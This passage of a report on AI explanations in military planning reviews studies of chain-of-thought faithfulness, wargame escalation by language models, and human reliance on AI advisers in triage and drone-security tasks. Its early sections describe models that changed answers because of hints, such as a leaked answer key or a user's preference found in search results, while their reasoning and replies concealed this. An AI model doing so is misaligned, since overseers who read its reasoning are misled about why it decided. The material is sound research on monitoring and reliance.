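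Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ran from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered too:

| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
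|---|---|---|
| You chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

A model advising a planning staff may read its own assessment from yesterday or a senior officer's opinion, and these closely resemble the two hints at the top. The reasoning left out those two hints most often.

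These percentages depend on how the test is run and scored. The figures above come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young's other method, which began by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes", gave 97.3 per cent for the professor hint instead of 53.9. The two methods give different scores when a model mentions the professor but argues for the professor's answer on other grounds. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's rate of 74.8 per cent is nearly double Anthropic's, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. A commander therefore can't treat a faithfulness rate as a fixed property of a model.

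An operator may also see only the final reply, without the reasoning that preceded it. Young searched both for keywords and found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. He suggests that the models suppress the information. The prompt may instead explain the gap, since it told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that gives only a letter cannot mention a hint. A request for a full justification might have produced more mentions. In either case, a mention that appears only in the reasoning doesn't help the operator if the software hides that reasoning.

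*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that models tended to write out their use of a cue even when they could have used it silently. Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can help catch bad behaviour without being a complete record of the calculation. That argument is reasonable, but it applies more easily to a monitor who reads thousands of transcripts and can tolerate missing some problems than to a commander who has to judge a single recommendation.

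### Cues that arrive with the data

In these tests the hint is in the question. In planning software, much of the information comes from database searches, whose results the program passes to the model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the hint's location makes a difference. They gave 15 models opinion questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of what the user would like to hear. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in a search result, sometimes as a plain summary and sometimes as raw emails or notes.

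Among answers that followed the user's preference, the share whose reasoning included a stated decision to do so was lower for every model when the cue came from a search. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Such disclosure was also less common when the cue was raw material than when it was a summary of the same preference.

Gema and colleagues tested an instruction that an officer might use to address this, which told models to attribute every piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. They compared how often models silently followed cues from each of the two routes. The instruction narrowed the gap between the routes on seven models, widened it on four and made no clear difference on the other four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models acknowledged cues in the user's message less often.

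The questions concerned politics and ethics, so the rates may not apply to estimates of enemy strength. But the same thing could happen in a headquarters. Staff emails often show which plan the general favours. A model that reads them could recommend that plan and give sound military reasons for it without mentioning the emails. The general would then mistake the model's agreement for independent advice.

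### Reasons in a simulated crisis

Researchers have also had language models play governments and explain their moves. The best-known study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera and colleagues (2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises its design. In each simulation, one of five models controlled all eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All the models escalated at first in every scenario, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. They tended to build up arms. Their escalation followed no predictable pattern and occasionally went as far as nuclear weapons.

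Rivera and colleagues also collected the models' stated reasons and found appeals to deterrence and to the advantage of striking first. A tired staff officer might find such arguments persuasive, but they don't show whether deterrence affected the model's choice. To find out, someone would have to change the facts that bear on deterrence, rerun the simulation and see whether the model chose differently.

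A second study in the same summary made that kind of comparison for decisions on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. It found that models acted most aggressively when they played the United States, and that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Researchers see such patterns by comparing many answers. A planner with a single rationale would read an argument about the crisis, and probably nothing to suggest that a different country's name or a different company's model would have led to milder advice.

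Newer models argue better, and *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes their reasoning in simulated nuclear crises as sophisticated. This makes the reasons they give more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to how they arrived at their advice.

### Checking a report and trusting an argument

A rationale can help its reader without being faithful, provided that it points to evidence the reader can examine. In an invented case, the analyst asks again about the enemy brigade. The model searches forty reports and writes:

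> The brigade will probably withdraw across the river within 48 hours. A drone filmed 14 fuel trucks at the northern bridge this morning (report 212). An intercepted message ordered the field hospital to move east (report 219). Armies that plan to withdraw usually move fuel and hospitals first.

She opens report 212. The footage does show 14 fuel trucks, but the drone filmed them yesterday, and they were driving towards the front. Report 219 matches the summary, except that the translator marked "east" as uncertain. She has found two problems in a few minutes. Neither check depended on how the model reached its answer, so the citations would have been just as useful if the model had based its answer on something else and added them afterwards.

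The summary's last sentence is a general claim about armies, and she can judge it as she would a colleague's. Armies also move fuel before they attack, and an attack would better explain trucks heading for the front.

She can't learn from the summary what made the model predict a withdrawal. Suppose that report 187, which the summary doesn't cite, contains a guess by a liaison officer that the enemy is pulling out, and that the staff has graded this officer unreliable. A tester asks the model the same question 20 times with report 187 and 20 times without it. The model predicts withdrawal 16 times with the report and 7 times without. Removing the report therefore lowers the odds of that prediction from 4 to about 0.54, a drop of 2.0 in log-odds. Anyone who trusted the model's stated reasoning would have thought the forecast rested on the trucks and the hospital, but much of it rested on the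 liaison officer's guess.

Citations also can't show what the model left out. If the model omits report 203, which records that the brigade has just received three weeks of food, the analyst could check every cited fact and never learn of the delivery. She would have to search for herself, or ask the model for the best evidence against a withdrawal and check that too. An American intelligence research programme called REASON, which Probasco and colleagues mention, takes a related approach. Analysts reach their own conclusions, and the software is meant to challenge them by looking for weaknesses in the reasoning.

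Probasco and colleagues also suggest how to make a forecast easier to examine. A system that displays "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" gives the commander nothing to look up. They prefer a statement that in 90 per cent of the cases where analysts observed certain indicators, unrest followed within a given number of weeks. Staff can then ask how many cases there were and whether any resembled this country. There may be few, since Probasco and colleagues estimate that data are available on hundreds of past uprisings at most.

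For calculations, a model's reasons can be made faithful by design. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a short program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. The program shows how the answer was produced, although someone should still check that it represents the question correctly. A logistics officer could use this method for fuel consumption or travel times. It would be of little help in judging an enemy's intentions, where the difficulty is mostly in deciding what the evidence means. For that, an analyst still has to read the reports, and she may wrongly think a fluent summary is enough.

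## Do reasons improve reliance? Soldier-detection aids and DARPA's programme

An analyst who accepts a fluent AI summary without opening the reports behind it has decided, perhaps without noticing, how far to rely on the AI. Psychologists were testing such decisions in a military setting long before today's language models existed. They used an aid that only indicated whether a photograph contained a soldier, and in one set of experiments they gave some users a reason for its mistakes.

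### Camouflaged soldiers at Fort Sill

Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues showed students at Cameron University in Oklahoma slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base. The students had to decide whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer, which was sometimes wrong.

*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) reports an experiment in which 91 students judged 226 slides, with or without an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. The probability of "misuse" (over-reliance on the aid) was 0.27, and that of "disuse" (neglecting its good advice) was 0.13. Misuse was more common at all three levels of reliability. These figures may not reflect reliance alone, because with only two possible answers, a student could agree with a wrong aid simply by making the same mistake.

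A year later, *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reported the opposite result, a bias towards self-reliance, in three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students said they preferred an automated aid to a human one, but they were more likely to neglect the automated aid's advice. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people expect a machine to be almost perfect, so its errors count heavily against it.

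*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies with the Fort Sill slides, which examined what happens when someone explains the aid's errors. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had told them why it might err. The experimenters' explanation was that the aid looked for shapes that people often form, and that other things, such as the shadow of a tree, sometimes form them too. Students who knew this trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

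The explanation was true, and a careful student could have used it to double-check human-shaped shadows. But it didn't help with soldiers the aid had missed, and it didn't include the aid's error rate. Its main effect may have been to make the errors seem excusable. This complicates the advice to tell users about a system's limits. The planners of the Hawijah strike would have had a reason not to use their model if they had known its limits. But explaining why a system makes errors, without helping users find them, can make a poor system seem acceptable.

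Telling people how often an aid is wrong may work better. In a later experiment, 24 participants did a simulated combat-identification task, and the experimenters told half of them how reliable the aid was at each stage. Those participants adjusted their reliance to the aid's reliability more appropriately than the others did.

### DARPA's programme, 2017 to 2021

None of these aids explained an individual verdict. DARPA set out to build systems that could explain their verdicts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for researchers who might apply for funding, listed the psychology of explanation as a topic alongside explainable models and interfaces. The programme began in May 2017 and ran for four years.

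In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the programme's aim as enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Their definition of explainable AI requires a system to explain its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. Most methods called explainable AI do less than this. A heat map of one image, for example, does little to help users predict the system's future behaviour.

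Eleven teams built the systems. A twelfth, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied what makes an explanation work for a person, and the Naval Research Laboratory acted as the independent evaluator. The teams chose test problems from two areas:

- In data analytics, a system picks out events of interest in large collections of images and video, and an analyst decides which to report or pursue. One illustration has the system label a scene as two trucks performing a loading activity.
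- In autonomy, a system learns to control a vehicle or play a strategy game. An operator studies an explanation of its behaviour after a mission and decides which future tasks to give it.

Five teams worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. DARPA expected progress from three technical strategies. Some teams altered neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise. Others used models with a readable structure. The third strategy was to experiment on an opaque model from outside, as LIME does. A team led by Charles River Analytics combined this kind of experiment with causal modelling. Its software added and removed concepts that people use, recorded the effect on the model, and turned the results into a narrative for the user.

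The programme planned thorough tests of its explanations with users. Gunning and Aha insist that nobody can measure an explanation's effectiveness from the model alone. Experimenters were to ask users how clear and useful the explanations were, test whether users understood individual decisions and the model as a whole, and have them predict what the system would do next. They were also to measure task performance and judge whether users trusted the system appropriately. An optional test was whether users could find and correct the system's errors.

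The plan had four test conditions. Three used the explainable system, with full explanations, partial explanations or none. The fourth used a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. This last condition matters because a team may give up some accuracy to make a model explainable. Users could then do better with the model's explanations than without them, but still do worse than they would have with a more accurate opaque model.

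*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the programme, recommends measuring how well the person and the machine perform together, not just how well each does alone. It also points out that experiments tacitly require users to explain the system to themselves. A group that receives no explanations will still form a theory of the system by watching it, so such experiments compare supplied explanations with users' own.

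They see promise in asking users to predict the AI's answers. That is a good test of whether someone understands a system, but a user could pass it and still misjudge when to rely on the system. For example, an analyst might know that the vision model will call any long truck with a cylinder a launcher, but not know which of those trucks are launchers.

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the programme's successes and failures at its end. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. Gunning and colleagues found no universal solution, because different users need different explanations.

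These conclusions are modest for a programme that was meant to produce appropriate trust. The finding about wrong answers is the most encouraging for military use, but later experiments contradict it more often than the other findings.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Neither trust ratings nor the rate at which people agree with the AI can show whether an explanation improved reliance. Both may rise because people follow more good advice, more bad advice, or both. To tell these apart, experimenters record the person's answer before and after showing the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice is right, but not both.

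The first covers cases where the person was wrong and the AI right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer:

A = correct switches / all cases with the person wrong and the AI right

The second covers cases where the person was right and the AI wrong. It is the share of these in which the person held firm:

B = correct refusals / all cases with the person right and the AI wrong

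Researchers call A "relative AI reliance" and B "relative self-reliance". If A is low, people are failing to use good advice, and if B is low, they are relying on the AI too much. Both would equal 1 if reliance were perfect.

In a hypothetical experiment, analysts judge images with an AI's advice, first without explanations and then with them. In each round, the analysts and the AI disagree 100 times. The AI is right in 60 of these cases and the analyst in 40.

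| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switches, out of 60 | 48 | 54 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Correct refusals, out of 40 | 16 | 8 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Final answers that follow the AI | 72 | 86 |
| Final answers that are right | 64 | 62 |

With explanations, the analysts follow the AI 14 more times, and they would probably report more trust in it. They gain six right answers by taking good advice and lose eight by taking bad advice. A developer who measured only trust or agreement would call the explanations a success, even though the analysts end up with two fewer right answers.

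The result depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. If p is that share, the change in the proportion of right answers is

p × (change in A) + (1 − p) × (change in B) = 0.10p − 0.20(1 − p)

This is zero when p is two-thirds. In the example p is 0.6, so the explanations reduce the number of right answers. If the AI were right in 75 of the 100 disagreements, the same changes in behaviour would raise the number of right answers from 70 to 72.5. An explanation interface that improves results during trials can therefore make them worse when the AI is used in unfamiliar conditions and becomes less accurate, even if its users behave exactly as before.

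Counting right answers also treats all errors alike. Missing a launcher and shelling a bus each count as one wrong answer, so a commander may reasonably care more about B than about the total. Both measures also need a known right answer, which moral decisions such as whom to treat first may not have.

### When checking is cheap

The pattern in the invented example has occurred in experiments on civilian tasks. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the person and AI together were no more accurate than when the AI gave its advice without explanations.

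In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) looked for conditions in which explanations would do better. They ran five studies with 731 participants, and most of the studies used a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and the participant could accept the suggestion or trace the route. Explanations made little difference to over-reliance on easy mazes but reduced it on hard ones, because following a suggested route through a hard maze takes much less work than finding one. Explanations that were harder to use helped less, and higher pay for right answers also reduced over-reliance.

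Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against the benefit. On this view, participants in many earlier experiments ignored the explanations, rather than being misled by them, because reading them did not make checking any easier.

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, draws a similar conclusion from the literature, arguing that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that explanations rarely do. A route through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, but a list of influential words in a review doesn't prove that the review is favourable, and a highlighted patch in an image of a truck doesn't prove that the truck carries missiles.

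This explains most of the disagreement between the experiments, and also why showing an agent's reasoning helped in a military task. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles while a software agent recommended plans. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose as the interface showed more of the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, and participants reported no extra workload. The participants had the missing information, so they could tell what the agent had left out once they saw which information it had used.

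An analyst looking at a single image usually has no such advantage.

### Auditing attacks on drones

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of reliance on a task close to military work. Drones depend on radio links, which an attacker can jam, flood with traffic or feed false signals. An intrusion-detection system looks for signs of such attacks in the network traffic and the drone's movements. The experiment used a learned classifier that was 81 per cent accurate.

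The 57 participants audited alerts after the event. Each first judged an alert, then used the interface assigned to them and judged it again. One third saw only the system's verdict. Another third had a dashboard with four tools:

- a graph of how the probability of an attack changes as one measurement varies;
- Shapley values for the measurements behind the verdict;
- a contrastive explanation showing the smallest changes that would alter the verdict;
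- a panel for changing measurements by hand to see what the classifier would do.

The last third could ask a language model questions. The model ran the same tools and summarised their results in prose, so the two explanation groups had much the same evidence in different forms.

All participants audited the same 20 alerts, and the system was right on 14. Nguyen and colleagues chose alerts for which the system's confidence did not predict whether it was right. This stopped participants from relying on the confidence score, but it also removed a cue that might help in ordinary use.

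| Average per participant | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| A: switched when the system was right | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| B: held firm when the system was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both interfaces made people more accurate but much worse at keeping a right answer. These results are compatible because the system was right on 14 of 20 alerts, so someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70. Participants who talked to the language model scored about the same, and those with the dashboard scored slightly higher. People who saw only the verdict scored lower because they rejected too much good advice.

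The explanations improved decisions on this set of alerts, but perhaps mainly because they led people to defer to a system that was usually right. If an attacker found a way to fool the classifier, that deference would be a serious weakness.

The conversational interface scored 4.10 for the usefulness and clarity of its explanations, against 3.90 for the dashboard, with almost no difference in trust. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a coherent narrative makes uncertainty less noticeable and the advice easier to accept. Their results fit that explanation, but the comparison between the two interfaces is weak evidence. Each group had about 19 people, and B is based on at most six alerts per person. The statistical tests compared all three groups together, so they don't establish that conversation was worse than the dashboard. The study also required participants to have experience of AI or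 machine learning, but not of operating drones.

The fall in B from 0.57 with no explanation to 0.29 or 0.11 is harder to dismiss. It conflicts with the DARPA finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. The tools gave participants a lot to examine but no quick way to check whether an attack had happened. A panel that lets users change the measurements shows what the classifier would do in another case, where it may also be wrong.

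### Trivia experts and skin lesions

People who know their subject and can check an explanation against something in front of them may be better at resisting wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in two tournaments with 16 AI systems as possible teammates. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

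The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Choosing the better of the two AI systems on every question would have given 77.6 per cent. When their first answer was right, teams abandoned it for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7 per cent of cases. That figure isn't comparable with the drone study's B, because it includes questions on which the AI systems agreed with the team, so there was no bad advice to resist.

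Explanations seem to have had little influence on teams' decisions. An observer who noted why teams changed their answers attributed 54.8 per cent of the decisions to agreement between the AI systems, 35 per cent to the players' own knowledge and 4.4 per cent to explanations. Confidence scores accounted for 2.2 per cent, and players who followed them were right only slightly more than half the time.

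Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question did better. With these, teams were 12 per cent more likely to give up a wrong answer. In one round, a player preferred one system's answer because its citation came from the question itself, although another system had supported the team's own guess with higher confidence. The team switched to the first system's answer, which was correct.

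Gor and colleagues also compared the features of explanations that accompanied correct answers with the features of those that players accepted. Coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question were good signs that an answer was correct, but quotations and wording that resembled the question influenced players more. Only grounding in evidence ranked high both as a sign of correctness and as an influence on players. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show what caused the players' choices, but the pattern fits the argument about ease of checking, since a player can reread a clue in the question in seconds.

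The cue teams used most was agreement between the two AI systems, which would be risky to rely on in a headquarters. Trivia systems built by different people may agree because the answer is right, but two military programs may agree because they were given the same mistaken report. Even in trivia, when both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10 per cent of the time.

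Warnings given before the task have had less effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a cancer score, a reliability score and a saliency map. During the introduction, some participants saw examples of strong or weak predictions. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

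Only this last warning reliably affected how well people's trust matched the system's performance, and only when they rated individual cases, not the system overall. Which 15 cases people saw mattered more than what the introduction contained, and their judgement did not improve over the 15 cases. Participants rated their trust but made no diagnoses, so the study measures opinion rather than reliance. Still, a single briefing on a system's weaknesses seems unlikely to protect a new operator much. The trivia teams did learn to choose better between conflicting AI answers, but they played for hours and quickly found out who had been right, whereas an analyst in war may never get that feedback.

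### Evidence for and against

All of these systems give an answer first and reasons afterwards, which Tim Miller thinks is the mistake. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that a recommendation narrows the user's attention to one option, which the explanation then justifies. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user names the hypotheses and the system supplies evidence for and against each one but need not recommend any.

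One way to build such a system uses the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is

W = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The fraction compares how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. The evidence supports the hypothesis if W is positive and counts against it if W is negative.

Suppose the analyst by the warehouse footage wants to test the idea that the truck is a missile launcher. In this invented case, the system returns three items:

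| Evidence | Probability if a launcher | Probability if not | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long cylinder on the truck bed | 0.8 | 0.2 | +1.39 |
| Parked near a supply road | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.41 |
| No escort vehicles in view | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 |

The weights can be added if the items are independent of one another given what the truck is. They sum to 0.19, which multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If one similar truck in ten is a launcher, the evidence raises the probability from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent. A classifier that displayed "missile launcher" with a heat map over the cylinder would have shown her the first item but not the third.

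She can also check the items separately. If the drone's camera covered only the truck and a few metres of road, she can discount the missing escorts. She can then ask to see the same table for a pipe lorry or a decoy.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this design in *Towards the New XAI*, using a task in which people judged house prices. Participants who received evidence for and against their hypotheses made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation with an explanation. They also did better than those who received an explanation without a recommendation. Compared with the group that received recommendations, they relied less on the AI when it was wrong, which raised B, but their under-reliance rose slightly, which lowered A a little.

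That is roughly the exchange a cautious commander would want, but house prices are an easy test. No enemy arranges the evidence a house buyer sees, and most people understand facts such as a house's size, age and condition. In an image, an opaque model would have to detect the cylinder before the system could weigh it as evidence. The system's probabilities also have to be estimated from past cases, and there may be few of these for rare weapons.

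The method also depends on the user thinking of the right hypothesis. If the analyst never considers that the truck might be a decoy, she won't ask about one, and the evidence on her screen may strengthen a wrong idea. This effect was strong in the trivia tournaments, where teams failed to take up available correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time when one AI system backed their wrong answer. A system could reduce the danger by always adding a hypothesis the user has not named. But each added hypothesis takes time to examine, and an analyst with two minutes may prefer a recommendation, even one she can't check.

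## Triage experiments with a machine adviser

The experiments in this section mostly use triage, which means deciding who gets treatment first, or at all, when there isn't enough for everyone. Researchers often can't score a choice as right or wrong when a medic has two badly wounded patients and one free bed, so they have measured things like whether people feel in control, follow their guidelines or take decisions back from the machine. Much of this work comes from TNO, a Dutch organisation for applied research.

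### Sixteen patients and too few beds

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) simulated a hospital during a pandemic. The participant sent each arriving patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. The screen showed the patient's symptoms and fitness, and also age, profession and marital status. Patients got worse while they waited for a decision. The researchers arranged the arrivals so that patients would compete for the last bed.

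Seven health professionals took part, each in a session of about two hours with an interviewer. They first dealt with 16 patients alone, and then with further sets of 16 under three divisions of labour:

- **Advice:** the software recommended a place for each patient and showed the chances of survival, and the participant decided.
- **Divided work:** the software handled routine patients and passed on those who raised a moral choice. The participant could change the division.
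- **Supervised autonomy:** the software decided about every patient, using values the participant had stated beforehand. The participant could only watch, and adjust those values for a later round.

The explanations included statements of confidence, feature attributions listing the patient details that counted most, and contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation could, for example, show participants who went against the advice why the software had not recommended the option they chose.

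These explanations had an advantage over a heat map because the software followed simple rules. For divided work and supervised autonomy, it gave a patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. It then added or subtracted 0.25 for each of four personal details, based on the participant's questionnaire answers. A total of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, and a total from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward.

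In an invented example, the patient is a 65-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms. The participant favours people under 60, health workers and parents, and gives no weight to gender. The nurse's score is 2 − 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.25, so she goes to the ward. If the participant had favoured people over 60, she would have scored 2.75 and gone to intensive care. A one-line explanation could report all of this faithfully.

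The participants hardly read the explanations. "All that text took too much time to read," one said. Another, watching the software decide by itself, said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. Yet all seven called the explanations useful in interviews afterwards.

Under the advice design, participants valued the survival statistics most. Five of them missed having the statistics when they moved on to divided work, and described them as an explanation, although the researchers had not intended them as one. Unlike the intended explanations, which were about the software, the statistics were about the patient.

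Participants also trusted the advice too readily. They felt confirmed when it matched their own opinion, and many changed their minds when it didn't. The advice came from ten people without medical expertise, who had judged each patient as if beds were unlimited. But one participant reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", and another ignored the explanations because he took the software to represent other doctors. One line on where the advice came from would probably have been more useful than any list of patient details.

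*Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a Radboud University thesis, tested how people do pandemic triage with either a biased or an unbiased machine adviser. People with the biased adviser did not correct for its bias. Neither adviser gave explanations, so the experiment does not show whether explanations would have helped. Van der Waa's participants had explanations but mostly did not read them.

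How much control participants felt depended on when they could see the effect of what they did. They felt most in control when the software only advised. Under supervised autonomy they felt little control and less responsibility, even though the software was applying their own stated values. None of them felt that filling in the questionnaire was a way of controlling it. Fatigue may have contributed, since supervised autonomy always came last in the session, but participants mainly complained that they could not overrule a decision.

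Van der Waa and colleagues therefore propose a "consequential" explanation for cases where control takes effect late. The software would simulate the results of an instruction and show them before acting on it. A doctor who answered that younger patients should have priority would see that this moves the 65-year-old nurse out of intensive care. The proposal is reasonable, but it comes from interviews with seven people about a system that had no such feature.

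### Putting a number on control

Meaningful human control is easier to demand than to measure. A much-cited account by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sets two conditions for it, but neither specifies what an experimenter should record. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people in charge of it. "Tracing" requires that at least one person who designed or uses the system properly understands what it does and what that means morally.

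In *Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) divide control into three measurable parts. They tested the measures on 21 people without medical training, using the same three divisions of labour, with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Everyone first worked alone, then tried the three divisions of labour in random order.

| Part of control | How the researchers measured it | Result |
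|---|---|---|
| Subjective: the person feels in control | Ratings of control, and contentment with four of their decisions shown again afterwards | No clear difference between designs |
| Normative: decisions follow the official guidelines | Share of decisions that a triage expert had judged compliant | 54% overall, highest with divided work |
| Moral: decisions follow the person's own values | Match with values stated beforehand, from −1 to +1 | Between −0.22 and 0.12, in effect zero |

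Oddly, participants rated their control similarly whether they made every decision themselves or none of them. Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that their subjective measures can detect differences between designs, but the differences they found were in other ratings. Participants found supervised autonomy less believable, less enjoyable and less morally burdensome. Either the questions about control were too imprecise, or people are poor judges of how much control they have. Van den Bosch and colleagues doubt one of the questions, which asked whether care had been well distributed. Someone could agree with that after merely watching the software distribute it.

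The figure of 54 per cent makes the participants' decisions look worse than they were. An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience had ruled on each patient separately, without considering how many beds were free. A participant could therefore break the guidelines by sending a very sick patient to the ward because intensive care was full, or by keeping a bed free for someone sicker.

Compliance was highest when person and software divided the patients and next highest when the software advised. Under supervised autonomy, it was no higher than when people worked alone. More patients also survived with advice or divided work than under the other two arrangements. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the gain over that round, but it can't explain why advice and divided work did better than supervised autonomy.

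Van den Bosch and colleagues admit that the moral score failed. They blame the questionnaire, which bluntly asked people whether factors such as marital status should count, without putting them in situations where they would have to act on their answers. They add that patient cards may not stir the emotions that moral judgement draws on.

The scoring may be as much to blame. Under supervised autonomy, a formula containing the participant's stated values made every decision, and the score was still −0.14. The researchers counted a preference for married patients as followed when a married patient went to intensive care and as violated when one went home. By that rule, sending home a married man with mild symptoms is a violation, although nobody who favours married patients would want him in intensive care. A better score would compare patients who were equally ill.

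### Telling people what may happen

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested explanations of consequences. Their 72 participants supervised a robot searching burning offices in a simulation based on the Rotterdam fire brigade's work with a real robot. The robot's software assigned decisions instead of advising on them. It kept the less morally sensitive ones and passed the others to the participant, who could always change the allocation.

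The software estimated moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6, with formulas fitted to the ratings of 54 people. For the decision whether to send in a firefighter to rescue a victim, the formula was

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

Here R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. If the temperature is above the safety limit and the victim is far from the source, M is 3.97 with 50 minutes left and 5.47 with 20 minutes left.

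Every participant worked with two versions of the robot. The less autonomous one handed over any decision that scored above 3.5, and the more autonomous one handed over only those above 5.0. With 50 minutes left, only the less autonomous version would hand over the rescue decision. With 20 minutes left, both would.

All participants saw the situation, the options, the allocation and the sensitivity score. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw feature contributions, Shapley values that showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the score. A third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written in advance. In one recurring choice, putting out a fire before evacuating a victim could end with fallen iron blocking the exit, while evacuating first could let the fire spread.

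People who saw the consequences overrode the robot's allocations more often than either of the other groups, mostly by taking decisions for themselves. When participants were ranked by how far they left the allocations alone, the average rank was 59 for this group, 78 for those shown feature contributions and 80 for those given no extra information, so feature contributions made almost no difference. The table gives the effect sizes, with an asterisk for statistically significant results.

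| Outcome | Effect of the robot's autonomy | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's competence | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Trust in the robot's morality | 0.36* | 0.19 |
| Leaving its allocations unchanged | 0.63* | 0.34* |
| Overall meaningful human control | 0.26* | 0.21 |

The explanation had about half as much effect on overriding as the robot's autonomy did. Another test of the link between explanation and behaviour gave a Cramér's V of 0.086, a small effect on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But the effect did appear where it should have. When the more autonomous robot kept decisions that scored above about 4.1, people who had seen the consequences took back more of them as the score rose, while the rate stayed flat in the other two groups.

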